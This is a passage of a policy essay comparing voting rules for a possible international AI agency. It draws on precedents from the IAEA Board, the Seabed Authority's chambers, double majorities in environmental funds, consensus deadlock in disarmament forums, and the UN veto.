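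The votes did not get inspectors into the sites that mattered most. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 vote. The United States soon joined the bombing, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran has since let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. The agency can't account for the 440.9 kg of near-weapons-grade uranium that Iran had before the attacks. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's president said Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Because of the war, nobody can tell how Iran would have responded to the votes alone.

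The Board could take these decisions largely because it does not count abstentions. Just over half the Board voted for the June 2025 resolution, but they made up 86% of the members that voted yes or no. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 resolution would have passed. If Russia and China had held vetoes, they could have blocked all three recent resolutions.

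### Reserved seats in aviation and labour

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, has a Council of 36 states. The assembly elects all of them every three years and must give adequate representation to the states "of chief importance in air transport". Even a leading state can lose its seat if too few members vote for it, as Russia did in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia failed to win the seat back in 2025.

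Reserved seats are more secure at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Governments have 28 seats on its Governing Body, alongside employers and workers, and states of "chief industrial importance" hold ten of the 28 without an election. The Governing Body decides which states qualify after an impartial committee considers the question, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's general conference. Members adopted an amendment in 1986 to abolish the ten reserved seats, but it could take effect only if at least five of the states holding them ratified it.

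The leading AI states would presumably prefer the ILO's method, because they might lose an ICAO-style election during a diplomatic crisis, when they would most want a seat.

### Which states would qualify for AI seats?

Designated seats require a ranking of states but not a precise measurement of each one's share. With ten designated seats, China would surely get one whether or not its smuggled chips counted.

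A ranking also gives the AI powers no reason to build more data centres, since each would have one vote however much compute it had. States near the cut-off would still have a reason to build them, because moving from eleventh to tenth place would earn them a seat.

No agreed criteria exist for AI, but an agency could measure at least these:

- the AI compute on a state's territory
- the number of frontier models that its companies train
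- its production of advanced chips, or of the machines and memory needed to make and run them
- its government's ability to test advanced models.

The United States and China would qualify easily. The Netherlands has a good claim because of its lithography machines, much as Australia has one at the IAEA because of its uranium. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory for AI chips, and Japan supplies much of the material and equipment for making them. The United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres, the United Kingdom has a strong government testing institute, and France has its own developer, Mistral. Those eight would leave two places, for which Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia could all compete. Taiwan would qualify because it manufactures chips, but China would object to giving it any seat.

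If Canada and Germany won those two places and the agency used the IAEA's eight areas, the ten would include no state from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Each of these four areas would therefore receive a regional seat, for a total of 14. Brazil would be a strong candidate for the Latin American seat. Russia and Poland might both claim the Eastern European seat, and Australia and Singapore might both claim the seat for South East Asia and the Pacific.

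The top two states have far more compute than the rest, so the other eight would have to be chosen on small differences between states with quite different strengths. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a testing institute counts for more than a data centre. The IAEA leaves such choices to the outgoing Board, and Iran has complained since 2015 that this produces a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

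A fairer procedure would combine Spain's proposal with the ILO's. The secretariat would rank states using data its inspectors had verified, the council would confirm the list, and any state could appeal to the assembly. During the 1956 negotiations, Egypt argued that states claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. Adopting this principle in an AI agency would give states near the cut-off a reason to declare their data centres.

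### The council in a 2025 draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

The agency would have an Executive Council of 15. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. The assembly would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats distributed by region. Each member would have one vote, and the permanent members would have no veto. The table assumes that all 15 vote.

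| Decision | Votes needed | The five permanent members alone | The ten elected members alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection, find a state in breach, and most other matters | 8 | can neither pass nor block it | can pass it |
| Appoint or recall the director-general, or allow exemptions from the training limits | 10 | can neither pass nor block it | can pass it |

The ten elected members could therefore take every decision of the council against the wishes of all five permanent members. A walkout by the five wouldn't stop them, because ten members also make a quorum, although one more absence would break it. Adding a sixth designated seat would let the designated members block a two-thirds majority together, because a council of 16 would need 11 votes and the ten elected members could supply only ten.

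The permanent members would seldom all be on the same side. The November 2026 committee vote on AI at the UN gives a rough idea of how such a council might divide. If the ten elected members had split in the same proportions, about four would have voted in favour, three would have voted against, and three would have abstained. With China and Russia in favour and the United States, the United Kingdom and France against, each side would have six votes. Neither would have the eight needed to approve an inspection, so the states that abstained would decide the outcome.

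Reserving seats for the Security Council's permanent members avoids any argument over criteria, but that list matches AI capability poorly. Russia would have a permanent seat, while the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to stand for election. Pakistan made a similar proposal at the IAEA in 1969, suggesting that only states with nuclear weapons should have permanent seats, but few others supported it.

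States without a permanent seat would rarely sit on the council. If every UN member joined and these 188 states took equal turns, each would serve one two-year term about every 38 years. They would still vote in the assembly, which would adopt the budget and could revise the treaty's technical annexes, but only on the council's recommendation.

### Would a seat without a veto satisfy an AI power?

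A permanent seat has some value even when the other members can outvote its holder. A state that never leaves the council sees every inspection report and helps to write most resolutions, while elected members do so only during their terms. India's record at the IAEA suggests that governments value this continuity. In 1956 its delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce a "colonial situation". India received a designated seat the next year, and by 1969 it was arguing that the most advanced states needed to take part continuously.

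The IAEA also shows that great powers will stay in a body that outvotes them, at least when the votes concern another country. Russia and China lost three important votes on Iran's nuclear programme in 15 months and remained on the Board. The Board seldom has reason to judge the five permanent members of the Security Council, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. If the Board refers a case they care about to the Security Council, they can also veto action there. An AI agency would mostly judge the United States and China, and its council could act against them directly. Under the draft treaty, eight members could order a state found in breach to give up AI hardware.

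The draft gives an AI power some protection besides its vote. A state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. However, a state that kept rejecting inspectors would soon look as if it had something to hide. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year, though the council could raise that limit by majority vote.

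A seat without a veto would probably be enough for decisions that require little sacrifice from the AI powers, such as approving inspections in other countries, setting reporting rules or choosing a director-general. For a halt order, the United States and China would each have to trust a majority of at least eight of 15 governments with control over some of their most valuable companies, and most of the 15 would change every two years. Either country seems unlikely to agree to that, and a later draft treaty does include vetoes. To avoid vetoes, the drafters could require more than a simple majority for a halt and reserve enough seats for the leading AI states to block one together. That would protect the United States if its allies held most of the reserved seats, but China would then have much less reason to accept it.

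## Could decisions need a majority both of the AI powers and of everyone else?

If the leading AI states had enough seats between them to block a halt order, the other members could reasonably ask for the same power. A double majority would give both groups that power by requiring a proposal to win two separate counts, such as a majority of the leading states and a majority of the others. Ideally, no single member would have a veto.

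Under weighted voting, rich states with enough votes can pass a proposal that everyone else opposes. A double majority prevents this because extra votes in one count can't make up for losing the other.

### Three double majorities

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, counts both states and population. A proposal normally needs the support of 55% of the members, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Forethought. With 27 members, that means 15 states. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population and could otherwise block almost any proposal, but the EU treaty requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so a proposal passes if only those three vote against it.

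The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those chemicals, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its rules. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* give seven seats to developing countries and seven to the other members. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group, under the procedure that UNEP sets out. The aim, according to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, is that neither donors nor recipients dominate. (The Protocol uses a similar double count to tighten its limits on chemicals.)

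When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any five members can therefore block it, and four can if they all belong to the same group. The group condition changes the result only when all seven members of one group and three of the other vote in favour.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, requires a double majority in formal votes. Under the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating states and of states that have supplied 60% of the contributions. The rule settled a dispute from the early 1990s, when developing countries wanted to move the facility away from the World Bank and towards the UN, while donors wanted to keep its bank-like character. One option under discussion would have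 left donors with a veto, according to Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo*.

Formal votes seem to be extremely rare in both funds. BES-Net's *69th GEF Council meeting* says the GEF's 32-member Council decides by consensus. The voting rules probably still affect the bargaining, because donors who know that four recipients can stop a proposal have little reason to force a vote.

But the funds mostly decide on grants, which are easy to bargain over. Members can cut a project's budget, add a project for the other side or wait for the next meeting, even though the GEF Council meets only twice a year. A halt order is much harder to compromise on, and the training run might finish before the next meeting. So the rarity of votes at the funds is weak evidence that a double majority would work smoothly for halts.

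### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority is a closer precedent because it regulates an industry that only a few states are equipped to enter. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction and has more than 170 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), the Authority's 36-member Council votes in four groups called chambers.

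| Chamber | Seats | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states with special interests or regional seats | about 20 | about 11 |

The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it can't, a substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. The remaining members, developed states with regional seats, belong to no chamber. *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (Wolfrum, 1995) points out that they can block a decision only as part of a group of 13 that denies it a two-thirds majority.

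A different rule covers applications to explore or mine. A commission of experts, which now has 41 members, examines each plan and can recommend approval by simple majority. If it does, the plan goes ahead unless the Council rejects it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, approval is automatic, normally after 60 days. Two of the four consumers can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. Wolfrum explains that the experts may consider only legal, financial and technical questions, which is meant to keep politics out of the decision.

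The 1994 agreement added the chambers as a concession to industrial countries, to compensate for dropping an older three-quarters requirement for some decisions. In 1982 the American delegation had complained that the Authority, as designed in the UN's new law of the sea convention, did not give a proportionate voice to the states its decisions would affect most. Wolfrum expected developing countries to hold between 22 and 25 of the 36 seats, which at the upper end of that range would give them the 24 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

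It also guaranteed the United States a seat without naming the country. The consumer group must include the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in November 1994, if that state wants to join. China can't take this seat even if its economy becomes larger than the American one.

The United States still hasn't joined. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but I don't think that can be the main reason, because the Clinton administration accepted the chambers, signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate. Approval there requires a two-thirds vote, and the full Senate has never voted on the agreement. Opponents objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue, and no voting rule would have changed that. Other members have kept the seat available, electing Italy as a consumer in July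 2026 on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

### Why the mining code is still unfinished

The Authority began work on its mining code in 2000 and has adopted rules for exploration, but not for commercial mining. The Council finished its second reading of all 107 draft regulations in July 2025, but much of the text was still in brackets, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* reports that members discussed 29 of 32 outstanding issues in March 2026. The talks will probably continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

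Any one of the 36 Council members can block the mining code, because adopting mining rules is one of four kinds of decision that require consensus. The chambers don't vote on the code, so they didn't cause this delay.

The 1994 agreement has a provision meant to limit the damage from a stalemate. If a state's company intends to apply to mine, the state can give the Council two years to finish the rules. After that, the Council must consider a pending application even if the rules aren't finished. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. The Authority still hasn't authorised any commercial mining.

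A chamber vote might not have produced a code either. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause, about a quarter of the membership. If the Council divided the same way, they would be too few to deny the code a two-thirds majority. But France and Germany, which have called for a halt to mining plans, won seats as investors for the term starting in 2027. With one more investor's vote, they could block a decision. States qualify for that chamber based on their spending on seabed mining, whether or not they now want it to happen.

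Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to license mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Its ocean agency has certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, and conservation groups have sued over it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Offering a government a seat with the power to help block decisions does little to restrain it if it never takes the seat.

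### Two chambers for AI

The simplest AI version would put the United States and China in one chamber and every other member in the second. Drafters would have to choose between the Multilateral Fund's rule, under which a majority of each group must vote in favour, and the Seabed Authority's, under which a majority of either chamber can block a decision by opposing it. In a chamber of two, either country could block a decision alone under the Fund's rule, but both would have to oppose it under the Authority's.

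The table is again for the council of 15, with all members voting and each equally likely to vote yes or no. The wider chamber has seven members. In the rows with the Seabed Authority's wording, a proposal also needs a simple majority of the whole council.

| Chambers | Condition | Patterns in which the proposal passes | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 AI powers, 13 others | Majority of each in favour | 12.5% | either AI power, or 7 others |
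| 2 AI powers, 13 others | Neither majority opposed | 37.5% | both AI powers together, or 7 others |
| 7 leading states, 8 others | Majority of each in favour | 18% | 4 leading states, or 4 others |
| 7 leading states, 8 others | Neither majority opposed | 32% | 4 leading states, or 5 others |

A majority in a chamber of two members requires both votes. If that chamber must approve a proposal for it to pass, the United States and China each have a veto, and the council passes even fewer proposals than it would with a simple majority and two explicit vetoes (18%).

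The Seabed Authority's wording removes the vetoes but leaves each AI power with very little protection. To stop a halt order against one of its companies, China would need either the American vote or the votes of seven other states. In an equal council with no chambers, the number would also be seven. The chambers would therefore help China only if its main rival voted with it, and the United States would be in the same position.

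### Adding chip suppliers and middle powers

A larger first chamber avoids this problem. Suppose its seven members are the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. A state could qualify by meeting any one of the criteria suggested for designated seats, with the compute criterion set at a minimum share, such as 1% of the world total.

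If more than seven states qualified, the agency could use the Seabed Authority's election procedure. Before an election, the Authority's assembly lists the states that meet each group's criteria. Each group then nominates its own candidates and rotates the seats if it has more candidates than seats. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one.

The criteria would need careful drafting. Wolfrum notes that the consumer group's test, 2% of world consumption or imports, didn't specify whether to measure each mineral separately or take an average, or at what stage of processing. An AI treaty would have to define AI compute and specify who measures it. It should also avoid tying a seat to a state's position on one date.

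Neither the United States nor China would have a veto in the wider chamber of seven, but China would be at greater risk of being outvoted. In the UN committee vote on AI in November 2026, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and presumably the Netherlands opposed the draft that China supported. Those four would be a majority of the chamber, so they could have blocked the draft there.

China would have to look to the other chamber for protection. If a proposal needed a majority in favour there, four of the eight members could block it. China had many supporters among developing countries in November, but that chamber's members would presumably be elected for short terms, while the American allies would keep qualifying for the first chamber through their chip industries or testing institutes. China might reasonably demand a different list of seven.

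Another option is to keep a single council and count votes twice, as the GEF does. Suppose a decision needed support from 60% of the members, and those supporters had to pay 60% of the budget, with contributions on the UN's current scale. The United States and China would pay about 42% between them, so they could block a decision together but not alone. The United States could also block one with Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. China would struggle to find similar partners, because Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia together pay only about 6%. Counting compute instead of contributions would be worse, because the United States would have a veto alone.

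The agency could copy the EU and require at least four states for any blocking minority. That would prevent one or two large contributors from blocking decisions by themselves, but it would also remove the protection that might have persuaded them to join.

### Fairness and deadlock

A double majority is fairer to the rest of the world than giving vetoes only to the United States and China, because the other members can also block decisions as a group. But it doesn't treat individual states equally. With worldwide membership, the second chamber's eight members would represent 186 countries, while the first chamber's seven would represent only themselves. The Seabed Authority has a similar imbalance, since three consumer states have the same blocking power as about eleven developing countries.

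Requiring a separate majority in each chamber makes deadlock more likely. If every chamber has an odd number of members, half of all possible voting patterns pass with one chamber, a quarter with two and an eighth with three. The risk of deadlock may be lower than these figures imply for budgets and appointments, but it could easily be higher for halt orders, because the leading states may all vote the same way.

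Drafters could reduce the harm by reversing the purpose of the Seabed Authority's rule on expert recommendations, which lets mining plans go ahead when the Council is divided. In an AI agency, a technical commission could recommend an inspection or a halt, and the recommendation would stand unless both chambers voted to reject it. With chambers of seven and eight, the leading states could no longer stop a halt alone, because they would also need five votes from the other chamber. The United States and China would give up most of the protection the chambers were supposed to provide, so they would be much more likely to accept this rule for inspections than for halts.

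## What happens when every state must agree?

Many disarmament forums decide only by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. These forums have produced a very successful treaty and a 30-year deadlock.

### How a chair reaches consensus

A chair usually consults delegations in private and then circulates a text. Delegations put square brackets around the words they dispute and write alternatives beside them, and the chair tries to clear the brackets by getting delegations to trade concessions. When no brackets remain, the chair declares the text adopted unless someone objects. Some bodies adopt texts in writing, counting silence until a deadline as assent.

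A government that dislikes part of a text can let it pass and then enter a reservation, which is a statement that it disagrees with a paragraph or reads it in a particular way. This puts the disagreement on record but doesn't undo the decision. (A reservation to a treaty is stronger, because it changes the state's legal obligations.)

Chairs have some discretion over what counts as an objection. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican president declared a text adopted over Bolivia's opposition, arguing that consensus did not give one state a veto. A chair who overruled a major military power this way in a disarmament forum would risk losing a state the agreement needed.

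If members can't reach consensus in the conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the chair must wait 24 hours, and then a two-thirds majority can decide. As at the IMF, a state that expects to lose that vote has a reason to settle for a small concession, whereas it could hold out for much more if consensus were the only rule.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, allowed a majority of its parties to decide in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely. More than 100 states sponsored the extension, so everyone knew it would win a vote, and the conference adopted it without one. But the same conference failed to agree on a review of how well states had kept the treaty.

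### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all nine states with nuclear weapons. Its rules of procedure require consensus for every decision (Conference on Disarmament, 2003). Members need consensus to adopt the agenda, set the year's programme of work, create a negotiating committee or invite a non-member to take part, and they would need it to abolish the consensus rule.

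The Conference last negotiated a treaty, the nuclear test ban, in 1996. No programme of activity has moved forward since, according to *Conference on Disarmament* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The members came closest in May 2009, when they adopted a programme of work after more than ten years of trying, as UN Geneva's *Adoption of the Programme of Work of the Conference on Disarmament* (2009) records. The programme included negotiations on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks and blocked the practical arrangements for starting. The programme covered only that year's session, so it lapsed and members had to begin again in January 2010.

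The presidency makes the problem slightly worse. It passes to another member every four working weeks, so each of the six presidents in an annual session has little time to build an agreement.

In 2025 the Conference on Disarmament held 29 formal plenary meetings and re-established five bodies for discussion, none of which had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thirty-two non-members asked to take part, but the Conference could agree to invite only 16 of them (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). Its 2026 agenda has the same items as its 2025 agenda.

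### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Support for new rules on autonomous weapons looked broad before the parties met in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

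The first dispute was over procedure. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day. The table, based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), follows the main text through the rest of the week. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

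| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Chair's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

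An instrument need not be legally binding, whereas a protocol would have been. The majority made most of the concessions because no text could pass without Russian and American agreement. Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate". States now have two more years to write the rules, but they have not settled whether the rules will be legally binding, and any party can block the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", and it does at least give states a text to work on.

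### The NPT review conferences

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. They have agreed on a substantive final document at only four of 11 conferences, not counting the 1995 decision to extend the treaty. At one of those four, in 1985, they saved the document by recording that certain states disagreed with the rest about a test ban.

The last three NPT review conferences all failed. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

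In 2026, after four weeks of talks, the main obstacle to agreement was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded on 22 May that consensus did not exist and never put the document forward, so nobody formally blocked it. He said he wanted to remain neutral. His decision spared every government from objecting in public, which would normally be the main drawback of blocking.

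### Taking the text to the General Assembly

States that lose patience with consensus can take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt the text and open it for signature, but the Assembly can't make any state join.

India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, and Australia brought the text to the Assembly three weeks later. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference in March 2013. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway, because the UN has no agreed definition of consensus, but Russia objected. The Assembly adopted the treaty five days later. Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons negotiated their treaty in 2017 under the Assembly's voting rules, so no single state could block it.

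| Treaty | For | Against | Abstained | Major states still outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 158 | 3 | 5 | India and Pakistan never signed; the United States and China signed but have not ratified |
| Arms trade, 2013 | 154 | 3 | 23 | Russia and India never signed; the United States signed but has not ratified |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 | all nine nuclear-armed states |

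Requiring every state to agree had its most serious legal effect on the nuclear test ban treaty, which is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. The treaty itself kept a form of unanimity, because it can enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. It has had some effect anyway, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests in the 25 years after it was adopted.

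The Arms Trade Treaty fared better. It entered into force in December 2014 and has more than 110 parties. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that doesn't support a treaty at first may still join later. The treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but it doesn't bind any state that has nuclear weapons.

### Is the rule to blame?

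Deadlock could result from the consensus rule or from disagreements that a vote would not resolve. The rule alone does not seem to explain the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, which completed the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992. The Cold War had just ended, and the United States and Russia both wanted the treaty. UNRCPD's *Conference on Disarmament considers issues relating to rules of procedure* (2015) reports that Jorge Lomonaco, who presided over the Conference in early 2015, thought members could bridge their differences only by changing its culture. Some members may not want to end the deadlock. Pakistan said in 2013 that it did not see why the situation caused "so much discomfort", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts*.

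The NPT conferences are stronger evidence, because their rules don't require consensus. If the parties can't agree, the president can defer the matter for 48 hours, and a two-thirds majority can then decide it. The parties have never adopted a final document by vote. They presumably expect that a document adopted over American or Russian objections would achieve little and might damage the treaty.

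Observers disagree about how deep the divisions at NPT review conferences go. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. If so, a vote on one paragraph might have saved the rest of the text. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Andrei Belousov, the head of Russia's delegation, told Kommersant that sharp and sometimes insoluble disagreements had appeared within the first weeks.

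The IAEA Board's June 2026 resolution on Iran is an unusually close comparison. The Board adopted it by majority vote less than three weeks after the NPT conference collapsed. The vote settled the text but did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

For the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, voting removed a real obstacle, because most arms exporters could regulate their sales without Iran, North Korea or Syria. Consensus therefore does most harm when an agreement can work without the states that object. A vote on autonomous weapons would have helped only in part. Most parties could have started negotiating a protocol, but a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have stayed out.

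A vote could allow an AI agency to proceed despite an objection from Belarus, but hardly despite one from the United States or China. A separate treaty that included neither country would leave out about 82% of the world's AI compute, based on Epoch AI's figures.

### What consensus protects

Defenders of consensus argue that governments comply better with decisions they have accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this argument. It has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so acceptance did not guarantee compliance. Members can also make decisions under the convention by vote, so negotiating it by consensus may have brought states in without slowing every later decision.

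States may also comply well with a text because it requires little of them. Russia will have no trouble complying with the November mandate on autonomous weapons, because Russia removed most of what it disliked from the text. Comparing compliance with a consensus text and a majority text is fair only if both require states to give up a similar amount.

Consensus also protects states in the minority. A two-thirds vote at the 2026 NPT conference could have produced a document that criticised Iran and left out the attacks on it. A small state in an AI agency might fear being outvoted in a similar way, for example on a rule banning new data centres in countries that have none. But a poor country that blocks alone may face pressure over aid or trade. The United States and Russia, which objected at the 2015 and 2022 NPT conferences respectively, are less vulnerable to such pressure.

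### Revising a training limit by consensus

An agency would need to revise its training limit as AI changed. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) expects an AI body to update even its scientific reports more often than the UN's climate panel, which publishes its reports every five to seven years.

The nearest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the five that Wasil and colleagues studied. Its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies that need an export licence, and update them by consensus, usually every year. This worked for a long time. For example, members repeatedly raised the performance level at which a computer needed a licence. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western officials accused Russia, a member, of blocking most new controls. By 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan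 and others were writing matching controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment into their own laws instead.

When every member must agree, frequent revision gives objectors many chances to block a change. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to any given revision, a council of 15 would pass one revision 86% of the time, but ten in a row only 22% of the time. A body with 128 members would pass a single revision only 28% of the time. Real objections come in clusters, but the calculation shows why a unanimity rule that is tolerable for one treaty may work poorly for annual decisions.

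A blocked revision also favours some members over others. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. If the limit stayed at 10^26 operations for five years, developers could stay under it and still train a system that would have needed 3.2 × 10^27 operations at the start. A state that wanted more powerful systems could therefore effectively loosen the limit just by objecting to any revision.

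Drafters could reverse the effect of a unanimity rule by making the limit fall every year unless all members agreed to keep it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a similar rule for trade disputes since 1995. A panel's ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it or one side appeals. Rejection almost never happens because the winning side would have to agree too. An AI power would find an automatic cut much harder to accept than a trade ruling, so the treaty might need to let a large majority suspend the cut.

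Consensus can still block other steps in the procedure. The WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing judges to its appeals body, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Governments that lose a dispute can still appeal, but the body can't hear their cases. An AI agency with an automatic training limit could fail in the same way if appointing its inspectors required every member's agreement.

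## Are vetoes the price of American and Chinese participation?

Under consensus, Belarus can block a decision as easily as China can. Drafters could reduce the number of states able to block decisions by giving vetoes only to the United States and China. The other members would then decide by majority or have no vote.

The argument for American and Chinese vetoes starts from the claim that an agreement fails if either country stays out, because that country's companies could continue work that everyone else had stopped. Neither government will let other states decide what it may do with a strategic technology, so each will join only if it can block decisions.

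The opening claim is well supported in the case of a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. It is harder to establish what the two governments would accept, and the usual evidence comes from the founding of the UN.

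### The bargain of 1945

When the great powers drafted the UN's structure at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944, they all wanted a veto in the Security Council. They disagreed over whether a state should keep its veto in a dispute it was involved in, as the Soviet Union insisted. At Yalta in February 1945, they compromised. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member can still veto sanctions or force against itself.

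The American government wanted the veto too. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull told senators in 1944 that the country would not stay in the planned United Nations for a day without a veto.

Smaller states, led by Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, fought the veto at the San Francisco conference. During the debate, Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show delegates what defeating the veto would mean. Evatt's proposal to remove the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The voting clause then passed by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

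The veto probably helped keep the great powers in the UN. No permanent member has left, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations. But the UN's founders expected the Security Council to act mainly against other states, such as a rearmed Germany. An AI agency would mostly regulate the United States and China, so giving them vetoes would interfere far more with its ordinary work.

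### The Baruch Plan

A year later, the United States demanded the opposite rule for atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and Baruch said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

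The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that began with disarmament. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. He rejected any weakening of the veto. The United States could count on a majority in the UN at the time, so a majority vote on Soviet violations would in effect have been an American decision. Today, China could similarly fear being outvoted on a council full of American allies, and the United States could fear being outvoted on one that resembled the General Assembly.

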